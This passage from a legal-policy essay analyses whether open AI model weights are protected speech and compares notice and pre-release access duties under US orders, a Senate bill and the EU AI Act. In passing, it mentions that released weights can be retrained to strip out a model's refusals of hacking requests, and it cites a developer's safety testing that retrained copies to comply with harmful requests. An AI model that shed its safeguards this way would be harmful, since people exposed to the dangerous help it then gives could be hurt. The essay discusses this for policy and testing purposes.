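Rozenshtein also borrows legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to the Junger decision. The Sixth Circuit had protected source code because it conveys ideas about programming, but Kerr replied that everything conveys ideas about itself. People learn more about a padlock by taking one apart than by reading a description, yet nobody thinks that selling padlocks is speech. Rozenshtein concludes that code deserves protection only when its use for communication outweighs its practical function.

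Two months later, on June 7, he joined two other law professors in defending a California bill on the safety of large models. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) stress that nobody writes a model's weights or can read them. They apply a Supreme Court test for conduct with a message, such as burning a flag. The person must intend to convey a particular message, and others must be likely to understand it. A developer who uploads billions of numbers produced by a training run seems to fail both parts of the test.

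Salib and his coauthors say the same of the model's output. A chatbot may tell a user that Paul was the best Beatle even though the user and everyone at the company that built it disagree. Salib and his coauthors still think the Constitution limits what the government can do with models, and that a law against models that criticize the government would be unconstitutional.

Mark and Scher reach different answers for different parts of a model. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, teach them in university courses and argue about them. Weights have a weaker claim because nobody discusses trillions of them one at a time. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design can be expressive even though its elevator shafts are not. However, they read the Ninth Circuit panel's decision in Bernstein's case as refusing to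 protect object code, when the panel had left that question open.

In *Securing the Weights*, an April 2026 conference paper, Trevino and Nikolich agree that sharing weights is conduct, because weights are mainly functional and people do not use them to communicate. They add that a court could protect people's right to receive a model's output without protecting the component that produces it.

### The argument that weights are a record of speech

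*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, July 26, 2024) answers these arguments. Paradis objects that people on both sides of the debate tend to lump instructions and data together. An AI system contains algorithms, which tell the computer what to do, and weights, which are the data the algorithms work on. In a language model, the weights record statistical patterns in an enormous collection of human writing. That writing is speech, and Paradis sees no obvious point at which encoding it as weights would remove its protection.

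Paradis also relies on the choices developers make before training about which texts to include and how much each should count. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms. He thinks that choosing training texts deserves the same protection.

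This part of his argument is strongest for a developer with a point of view. Suppose a church trains a small model on its own sermons and publishes the weights. It chose every text for a reason, and users will recognize the result as the church's. It is harder to say what a company means by training on a large share of the public internet. The majority's discussion in *Moody* was also guidance to lower courts rather than part of the ruling, and it concerned posts that people could read.

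Paradis limits his claim to language models. For a model of protein folding, he assumes that weights get whatever protection scientific data get. Rozenshtein anticipated the comparison to scientific data. He accepts that weights resemble the raw output of a DNA sequencer, which is just as hard to read, but argues that people mainly use weights to run a model rather than to learn about the world. Most people who download a model do use it that way, but some researchers download weights to study them. Judges Fletcher and Nelson had the same disagreement over Snuffle.

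Another argument focuses on the people who use models, because the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, accepts that people cannot read weights directly. But CDT (2024) told the Commerce Department that weights are arguably more expressive than encryption code, because anyone can use software to generate text and images from them. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted in the same consultation, also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models.

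*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, develops the argument about readers most fully. It cites *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad, in this case a Chinese magazine, until the American addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Court found that the law burdened the reader's rights. The paper also cites *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court would not let a city hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and the public would have had less to read.

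Barthold's argument is about what models produce, so it applies to weights only indirectly. If a restriction on publishing weights leaves people with fewer models, it also reduces what they can read and write with them. Rozenshtein accepts part of this, since the government could not ban a video game merely because it consists of object code. But he argues that most people use models on a company's servers and do not need the weights. That argument became less persuasive in June 2026, when Anthropic switched off two hosted models after the Commerce Department's letter. People who run downloaded weights on their own computers cannot lose access this way.

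The argument also assumes that a model's output is speech, or at least information that people have a right to receive. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) deny this in *Intentionally Unintentional*. They argue that a language model does not mean anything by its words, so nobody is speaking and users have little or no right to listen. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and Judge Anne Conway doubted that the chatbot's output was speech. The case later settled. Barthold answers that courts cannot sensibly measure how much human choice lies behind a work. Nobody would deny protection to Jackson Pollock's paintings, even though he did not know exactly where his paint would land.

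The argument about readers and users is probably the best one for protecting weights, because it does not require a court to find a message in the numbers. But it protects weights only as a means to something else, so the government could answer that people who cannot download one model still have many others.

### Does it matter that people cannot read weights?

Both sides accept that nobody can read a model's weights, but they disagree about whether this matters legally. Paradis points out that almost all electronic speech is unreadable in its stored form. A digital photograph is a string of numbers until software turns it into a picture, but it is no less protected than a print.

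A 2001 decision about software that unlocked DVDs, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, supports this. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, imagined an author who wrote a novel in the ones and zeros of object code, and said the novel would be "no different for constitutional purposes" from one written in English. A machine-readable format therefore cannot be enough to remove protection.

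But weights differ from the novel and the photograph. Software can turn the novel's ones and zeros back into the book its author wrote, and every reader gets the same text. A language model's weights don't encode a single text, and users who ask different questions will get different answers. Paradis replies that the Supreme Court has never required speech to convey a definite idea. It protects music without lyrics, for example. This is a good reply to the claim that speech must have a clear message, but the comparison with music is imperfect because a composer chooses the notes.

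The claim that nobody can understand what weights do is also too strong. In 2024, Salib and colleagues wrote that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power just to begin making sense of a medium-sized model. But researchers can work out what some individual neurons do. A neuron is a small unit that uses some of the model's weights to turn several numbers into one. Some neurons respond mainly to one recognizable feature of the input.

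No judge appears to have considered such research, so how a court would treat it is a matter of inference. It would probably not change the result for most releases. Researchers learn what a neuron does by running the model and analyzing it with software, which Rozenshtein had already allowed for in 2024. Being able to understand something also does not make it speech, just as a padlock is not speech even though a locksmith understands it completely.

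The research could matter more for some plaintiffs than for others. Bernstein's lawyers persuaded the Ninth Circuit panel with evidence that cryptographers used source code to explain ideas to each other. Similarly, a researcher might train a tiny model to show how neurons learn to add numbers, label each neuron, and publish the weights so that colleagues can check the explanation. A court might well protect those weights because they are part of a scientific argument. That reasoning would not help a company whose customers download a large model to write emails. The case against protection would be stronger if it relied less on whether people can understand weights and more on whether people publish them to communicate.

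### When a court protects code but allows the restriction

Eric Corley's magazine, *2600*, posted a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption from DVDs. Eight film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans distributing tools that get around copy protection. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order forbidding Corley to post it. The court found the order lawful because the DMCA regulated what DeCSS did to a DVD, and any effect on programmers' ability to share ideas was incidental.

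The outcome depended on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification a court demands from the government. If a law restricts speech because of its subject or viewpoint, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. If a law has another target and affects speech only as a side effect, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. An important interest is then enough, and the government does not have to choose the least restrictive method. If no speech is involved, an ordinary economic regulation needs only a rational basis, which is easy to show.

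Other courts have ruled similarly to the Second Circuit. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered another First Amendment challenge to the DMCA. Atkinson and colleagues note that the government conceded that code written for people to read is expressive, but still won under intermediate scrutiny. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech. The judge let the prosecution continue.

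The disputes over 3D-printed guns are the closest comparison to weights, because a printer can use the files directly and few people would read them for their ideas. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take its gun files off the internet because posting them might be an unlicensed export. The company sued and asked for an order that would let it publish while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit court of appeals upheld a lower court's decision not to grant the order. The majority thought the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest, and did not decide whether the files were speech. A dissenting judge cited Corley's case to argue that the First Amendment applied.

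Mark and Scher describe a similar result in *Rigby v. Jennings*, a later case about Delaware's restrictions on gun files, where the court again did not decide whether the files were expressive. Judges seem willing to avoid this difficult question when they think the danger is serious enough. A judge could do the same with weights by assuming they are speech and asking whether the rule passes intermediate scrutiny. Courts have often used this approach for code, so it is the most likely one for weights.

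The government would still have to show, as the Sixth Circuit required in Junger's case, that the harms are real rather than conjectural and that its rule would directly reduce them. A printed gun can obviously shoot someone, but to justify a rule on open weights, the government would need evidence that publishing models of a particular kind adds to an existing danger.

How BIS chose which models to cover would also affect the level of scrutiny. BIS could cover every model trained with more than a certain number of operations, as ECCN 4E091 did, regardless of the content of the model's output. Paradis would still want strict scrutiny, because he compares limiting a language model's size to limiting a photograph's resolution. Most judges would probably see a computing threshold as neutral. But CDT objects that training compute does not clearly correspond to any particular risk, which would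 make it harder to show that the rule was well targeted.

BIS could instead cover models that give useful instructions for making biological weapons. Such a rule would fit the danger better, but officials would have to examine what the model writes, and Mark and Scher warn that a court might then apply strict scrutiny. BIS would have to choose between a threshold that looks content-neutral and one that is easier to justify.

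### Three duties the government could impose

A government that wants to know about open-weight releases could require developers to get permission, send a notice, or hand over a copy for testing. Each duty raises different constitutional problems. The main doctrine for notices and copies is compelled disclosure, which limits the government's power to make people provide information. The results in this table are predictions, since no court appears to have ruled on any of these duties as applied to model weights.

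| Duty | Main doctrine if weights are speech | Likely result if weights are speech | Likely result if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get permission before publishing | Prior restraint | Unconstitutional without strong safeguards, and doubtful even with them | Constitutional if the government has a rational reason |
| Send a notice on publication | Compelled disclosure | Constitutional if the notice is short, factual and useful | Constitutional |
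| Hand over a copy before release | Compelled disclosure, or prior restraint if the developer must wait for approval | Uncertain | Constitutional if the government has a rational reason |

The last column assumes that the agency has the power to make the rule. Even if weights are not speech, the First Amendment would still apply in some cases. Rozenshtein accepts that it would apply if someone posted weights to protest AI regulation, although he thinks the government could still win. Users might also object that a broad ban stopped them from receiving information.

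### Permission

If weights are speech, a license requirement is a prior restraint. CDT expects it would almost certainly fail without strong procedural protections. These protections come mainly from *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case that the Ninth Circuit panel applied to the license requirement in Bernstein's case. Mark and Scher list four requirements: clear standards for refusing a license, a prompt decision, access to a court, and the burden of proof on the government.

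Under a license system with these protections, a developer might apply on March 1, and the agency might have until March 15 to object. If the agency did nothing, the developer could publish. If it objected, it would have to go to court at once and show that the model met a published definition of danger. The rules that Bernstein challenged, by contrast, had neither a final deadline nor court review.

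Mark and Scher think that the government might not have to provide all these protections. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without following *Freedman*, because the city was managing a shared space without regard to what people said there. The city still needed adequate standards, and courts had to be able to review its decisions. The comparison with weights is weak because a park official who refuses a permit for one day can offer another, while refusing a license for weights may stop them from ever being published.

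Even with good procedures, the government would also need a good reason to refuse a particular release. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills such as resolving conflicts. They argue that open models could strengthen dangerous groups in a similar way. But the law in that case covered help coordinated with a designated group and left people free to speak independently on the same subjects. A developer who posts weights for everyone is much closer to an independent speaker.

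If the government ordered a developer not to publish, it might have to show the direct, immediate and irreparable damage that two justices required in the Pentagon Papers case. It met a similar standard once, in 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A court order against one American release could likewise become pointless if a foreign developer published an equally capable model.

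### Notice

A duty to send an email when the weights go online does not let any official refuse or delay publication, so *Freedman* should not apply. Whether the government can make a publisher provide the information depends partly on who the publisher is. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed the government to require purely factual disclosures in commercial speech, provided they were reasonably related to its interest and not too burdensome.

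Courts are stricter about compelled disclosure outside commerce. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised had reached charities. But it said the state could publish the financial forms that fundraisers had to file with it. Sending the encryption email was more like filing a form with an official, which is less intrusive than having to change what one says to an audience.

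CDT gives several reasons why a notice requirement modeled on the encryption rule would hold up better under the First Amendment than most disclosure rules. Requiring developers to notify the government at or after publication does not raise the problem of prior restraint. Requiring disclosure to one regulator for a specific purpose is easier to defend than requiring disclosure to the public. It is also safer to require objective facts, such as a web address, than explanations of editorial decisions. A rule requiring developers to explain how their model handles political questions would be much more vulnerable.

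Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describe California as an early test case. A ruling against requiring detailed public reports would not necessarily affect a requirement to send an agency a one-line email, though a broad ruling might.

A small burden can still violate the First Amendment. The postcard in *Lamont* took less time to complete than an encryption notice. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), which Barthold also cites, the Supreme Court overturned the punishment of a union leader who had addressed workers in Texas without first getting an organizer's card, although state law required little more than registration. In both cases, someone had to complete a formality before speaking or receiving speech. A notice requirement for model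 weights would share that feature only if the notice had to arrive before the developer uploaded them.

The government would also have to use the notices. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the names confidential, but it collected them from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to investigate anyone. Donor names are far more sensitive than a web address, so the case is not a close match, but it shows that a court may ask what an agency does with the information it collects. BIS never published an explanation of what it did with its encryption emails.

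Two details of the encryption rule would be risky to copy. BIS's standard form asked for the name of the person submitting the notice, which would prevent anyone from publishing anonymously, and the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political writing. BIS could instead accept a web address and a working email account. Under the encryption rule, someone who forgot to send the email had also made an unlicensed export. A court could see that as a license requirement with an exemption for anyone who sends notice. A modest fine for a missing notice would be safer, because publishing the weights would be lawful even without one.

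### A copy for testing

A duty to hand over a copy would add very little after publication, since officials can download the weights like anyone else. The duty matters only before release, when it could give the government time to find dangerous abilities. CDT recognizes that this timing makes the duty easier to justify but harder to distinguish from a prior restraint. Officials who have the model could press the developer not to release it, even without the legal power to block it. CDT does not predict which consideration would outweigh the other.

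If the developer could still publish on the planned date after delivering the copy, whatever the tests found, a court would probably treat the duty as compelled disclosure. If the developer had to wait for a satisfactory result, the test would be a license and would need the *Freedman* protections. A fixed 30-day waiting period with no power to refuse publication would fall between the two. It would still stop speech for a time, and a month can be a long delay when competitors release new models so often.

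It also matters whether a test measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer network, or what it says, such as hate speech or false claims about elections. CDT thinks that requiring developers to report results from tests of what a model says would raise serious constitutional questions. Barthold goes further, treating almost any official control over a model's answers as censorship, though he accepts that the government can regulate a company's cybersecurity.

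Atkinson and colleagues suggest that making a developer reveal its weights could count as compelled speech, but add that the doctrine does not fit well. Most compelled-speech cases involve a government forcing someone to carry a message, and a developer that gives a file to a government laboratory does not appear to endorse anything. An open-weight developer would also give up very little secrecy, because it intends to publish the same file a few weeks later.

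## Notice and access duties for AI models, in force and proposed

As of December 2026, no federal law requires an American developer to notify the government when it publishes model weights. The nearest US measures are a voluntary testing scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 and a Senate bill from July that would make pre-release access mandatory. The European Union requires notice of the largest models, including open ones. The United States also had a reporting duty from 2023 until January 2025.

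Most of these measures require more than the email notice under the encryption rule. The American proposals of 2026 would give officials the model itself before its public release.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Developers cannot look up the threshold, so they have to ask the government whether their models meet it.

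A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, which are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get the model early to strengthen their defenses. The public may get the model later than the partners do, although summaries often describe the period as 30 days before release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on June 6 and to everyone else on June 20, the government could have it from May 7.

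The order contains no penalty for declining to participate. It states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats this point. An essay on the legal site Just Security argues that the administration could not have lawfully created a permit system anyway, because the order does not invoke a statute that would allow one.

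Some critics, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, consider the scheme "voluntary" in name only. The Anthropic letter makes this more plausible, since a company that has seen the Commerce Department shut off a competitor's models has a strong reason to volunteer. But that pressure comes from export control law, and the order does not add to it. The pressure would also be weaker on an open-weight developer, because BIS has little power over weights once they are public.

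The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the government defines covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that companies that join may face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. The government had some access of this kind before the order, under agreements that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release.

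### The unpublished framework and open weights

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework, which officials previewed to AI companies at the White House on August 4, introduced that distinction. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework defined a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models.

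At the same meeting, the officials told the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a *WIRED* report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

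It is not publicly known whether the White House made that change. On September 2, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), a page from the nonprofit Protect Democracy, still described the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the points that remained unclear.

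Protect Democracy had sued on September 1 to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages. It did have to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the list:

- a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
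- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government cites as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages, dated June 25 to September 17 and mostly emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to receive a model early

The framework document predates the August reports, so even its release might not show how the government treats open models now. The messages are more informative. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Developers have evidently been giving the government information about their customers as well as access to their models, and officials have been deciding which of those customers may get access first. A developer that releases an open-weight model to everyone at once has no such list to submit.

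The exemption also fits the framework's reliance on cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. Chinese laboratories are unlikely to volunteer for NSA tests, but this does not explain why the framework left out open models from American companies.

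### The Secure AI Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) on July 21. Under section 3, a provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. Access would include the weights, configuration files and any other software needed to run the model.

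The bill would cover a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It has no compute threshold. A new board within NIST would develop the tests for such performance. Section 3 sets no deadline for those tests and does not delay the access duty until they are ready, so developers might at first have to judge for themselves whether the duty applied to them.

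The words "could be modified" matter most for open weights. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can control who retrains the model, but if it releases them, anyone can try to train the refusals away. The bill would cover the model in either case if such a change were possible, but the risk is easier to demonstrate when the weights are open.

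Section 3 contains no exemption for open-weight models. It also does not define "provider", so a university that retrains a published model and posts the result might be one, as might the website that hosts the file. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, an earlier Senate bill that lapsed in January 2025, was clearer about open releases. It defined deploying a model to include releasing it as open source.

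The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that Warner's bill would not let the government block a release. The provider could release its model before the NSA finished testing and would not have to fix anything the tests found. The NSA would only share guidance, which the provider could ignore. By contrast, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

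A provider that failed to give access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance, and the bill sets no maximum. Even after it gave access, the fine would keep growing until the provider received the guidance, so the total would depend partly on how quickly the NSA worked.

Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to correct the violation by giving the NSA access and withdrawing the model from commerce. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. An open-weight developer can delete its own copy but cannot withdraw those that other people have downloaded and reposted, so it might be unable to use the grace period. It could answer that the fine applies only to a model "controlled by" the violator, and that it no longer controls those copies. The bill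 does not make clear whether that reading is correct, and millions of dollars could depend on the answer.

Warner's bill would also give NIST 90 days to set up a registry, and each provider would have to register a frontier model before introducing it into commerce. The bill's wording is "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public". King & Spalding describe this as a public registry, but the phrase could mean that only the models are public. Providers could contest the need to register. The daily fine applies to the access duty, and section 3 contains no separate penalty for failing to register.

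Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate's official record lists only the version Warner introduced, and King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in that form before the session ended. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and Warner would have to introduce it again.

### The European Union's duty to notify

Article 52 of the EU AI Act of 2024 already requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, if the model's capabilities are great enough to pose "systemic risk". The provider is the company or person that develops the model and places it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 51 presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold BIS chose for ECCN 4E091. The Commission can also designate a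 model as posing systemic risk if it learns about the model without notice from the provider.

The provider must send the notice within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will meet it. Because developers plan large training runs well in advance, the deadline can fall before training has started. The provider must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, but does not have to send the weights. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

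The act relaxes some duties for open-source models. Under Article 53, their providers do not have to prepare certain technical documentation if they publish the weights under a free license, along with information about the model's architecture and use. This exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, and it does not cover the duty to notify, which is in a different article. According to the act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because measures to ensure compliance may be harder to apply after the release.

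Notifying the Commission does not delay a release, and the provider does not need a reply. But the notice also obliges the provider to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can later order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

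The duty began to apply on August 2, 2025. In guidelines published that July, the Commission told providers to estimate a model's training compute before starting a large run, so that they can notify it in time. The Commission's power to fine providers began on August 2, 2026, but providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta has this later deadline for its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in July 2024 and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A developer that released an open model trained with the same amount of compute today would have to notify the Commission within the two-week deadline.

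Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, a requirement that had no equivalent in the encryption rule.

### The US reporting order of 2023

The United States imposed a similar duty before the EU did. In Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", his term for powerful general models that could threaten security. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government gather information from industry for national defense.

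Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. They did not have to submit the model, and the government gained no power to stop a release. The order made no exception for developers that planned to publish their weights, although asking how weights are protected makes little sense once they are public. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the act to compel reports.

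In September 2024, BIS proposed making this a permanent regulation. Companies would have reported every quarter any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions on the same subjects as the order, and they would have had 30 days to answer. Because the rule covered planned training runs, an open-weight developer would have reported to BIS months before it had anything to publish.

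The proposal never took effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. BIS had not issued a final rule by then. The Defense Production Act remains law, so a later administration could try the same route without amending the EAR or seeking a new statute from Congress. It would still need to show that the act covers routine reporting by companies that are not supplying the military. No court decided that question while the order was in force.

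### Monitoring and registries

Biden's order also asked for advice on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, gave it in July 2024, after the consultation in which CDT and the Abundance Institute had argued for free speech protections. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, because the evidence did not show that restrictions were necessary or rule out a future need for them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, judge it against set indicators of risk, and act if the risks became serious enough.

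NTIA's plan for collecting evidence did, however, include steps to "encourage, standardize, and, if appropriate, compel" auditing and transparency. NTIA also wanted officials to study closed models, because their abilities are a good indication of what open models will soon be able to do. A notice rule would fit the monitoring part of this plan, but a web address would provide very little of the information about risks and uses that NTIA wanted.

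In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and colleagues propose that governments keep national registries of frontier models, as they do for products in other high-risk industries. Developers would report a model's size and architecture, the computing power and data used to train it, and the results of safety evaluations. Governments would enforce this mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models, rather than through fines, so unregistered developers would lose their customers.

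That method might work better than a fine for open weights. A bank in Chicago could check the registry before installing a downloaded model, even if the developer were in Beijing and beyond the reach of an American court. The method would not stop a private user who ignored the registry. It would also put a duty on every commercial user of a model. BIS avoided this by requiring a notice only for the initial export of encryption code.

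### How the duties compare

The duties differ most in their deadlines. Suppose an American company decides on February 1 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and release it in the United States and Europe. It finishes training on May 1, gives the model to a few partners on June 6, and posts the weights on June 20.

The EU's deadline would be February 15. Under Executive Order 14409, the government could have access from May 7 if the framework covered open models and the company volunteered. The Secure AI Act would require access by May 30, or by May 16 if giving the model to partners counted as introducing it into commerce. A rule copied from the encryption regulations would require an email on June 20.

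| Instrument | Who must act, and the trigger | Deadline | What the government gets | Can it block release? | Penalty | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption rule, as amended in 2021 | Publishers of source code that uses non-standard cryptography | In practice, on publication | A web address or a copy of the code | No | The code stays subject to the EAR, so posting it may be an unlicensed export | Does not cover model weights |
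| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Developers that volunteer, if the NSA finds that the model meets a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Access to the model | No | None in the order | Left out in August 2026, with officials considering a change |
| Secure AI Act (2026 bill) | Providers of models that are, or could be modified to be, highly capable at dangerous tasks | At least 21 days before release | Weights, supporting software and a registry entry | No, but correcting a violation means withdrawing the model | At least $100,000 a day for failing to give access | No exemption in section 3 |
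| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Two weeks after meeting the condition or learning that the model will | Information showing that the model meets the condition | Not through the notice, though the Commission can later restrict or recall a model | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher | Covered |
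| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Companies developing models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Ongoing reports | Training plans, security measures and test results | No | None in the order, which relied on the Defense Production Act | No exemption |
| BIS proposal (2024, never in force) | Companies training models above 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months | Every quarter | Notice of training, then answers to BIS's questions | No | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | No exemption |

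## How a notice rule for open weights could work and what it could achieve

The encryption rule supplies a template for most parts of a notice rule for open weights, but two differences between AI models and source code complicate it. People constantly modify popular open-weight models and post the results, so the rule would have to define which versions need their own notice. Officials would also have to run and test a model to learn what it can do, because they can't learn this by reading the file.

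### Which releases would need a notice

BIS could start with a threshold for training compute, as it did in ECCN 4E091. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it, so they can tell for themselves whether the duty applies. But compute is an imperfect guide to danger. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, warns that a rigid threshold catches inefficient or harmless models and misses efficient dangerous ones. Distillation makes compute an even worse guide, because it can give a small model some of a larger one's abilities with far less computation.

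De Gregorio would rather control specific abilities that tests have demonstrated, such as consistently writing working attacks on critical software flaws. That fits the danger better, but a developer would have to run the tests before it knew whether it had to email the government. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from an American AI company, shows how much work serious testing takes. Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and retrained copies of both models to comply with harmful requests so it could see what they would do. Few university groups could do all of that for every release.

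Thinking Machines then asked whether its models would add material risk beyond the open-weight models that people could already download, and concluded that they probably would not. A rule built on that question would most closely match the 2021 encryption amendment, which kept the email requirement only for non-standard cryptography. But it would be much harder to apply, because a developer would have to run benchmarks, and the best public model might change before the results came in. Under the encryption rule, a programmer can look up whether a standards body has adopted a cipher, and the answer rarely changes.

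Thinking Machines also cautions that a model that isn't the most capable can still add risk if it makes a harmful ability easier to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper on the costs and benefits of releasing weights. A weaker model that ran on a laptop could give many more people a dangerous ability, yet a test of capability alone would exempt it. And as long as Chinese developers lead in open weights, most American releases would fall below the best public model, so a test based only on novelty would produce very few notices.

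A combination would work better. Every developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would send the email, since the threshold is easy to apply and the email takes little effort. The developer of a smaller model would send one only if its own tests showed that the model outperformed every public model at a listed dangerous task. Some developers would avoid the duty by not testing, but preventing this would require thousands of small developers to run expensive tests.

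### What the email would contain, and who would read it

A useful email could still be short. It would give the web address, the number of training operations, any public model the developer started from, and a hash of the file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one weight produces a different one. Investigators who found a model on a seized computer could use its hash to check whether a developer had reported it.

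De Gregorio also suggests that developers label any offensive abilities they discover before release. Reporting results they already have would add little work, but requiring new tests would turn a five-minute email into weeks of preparation.

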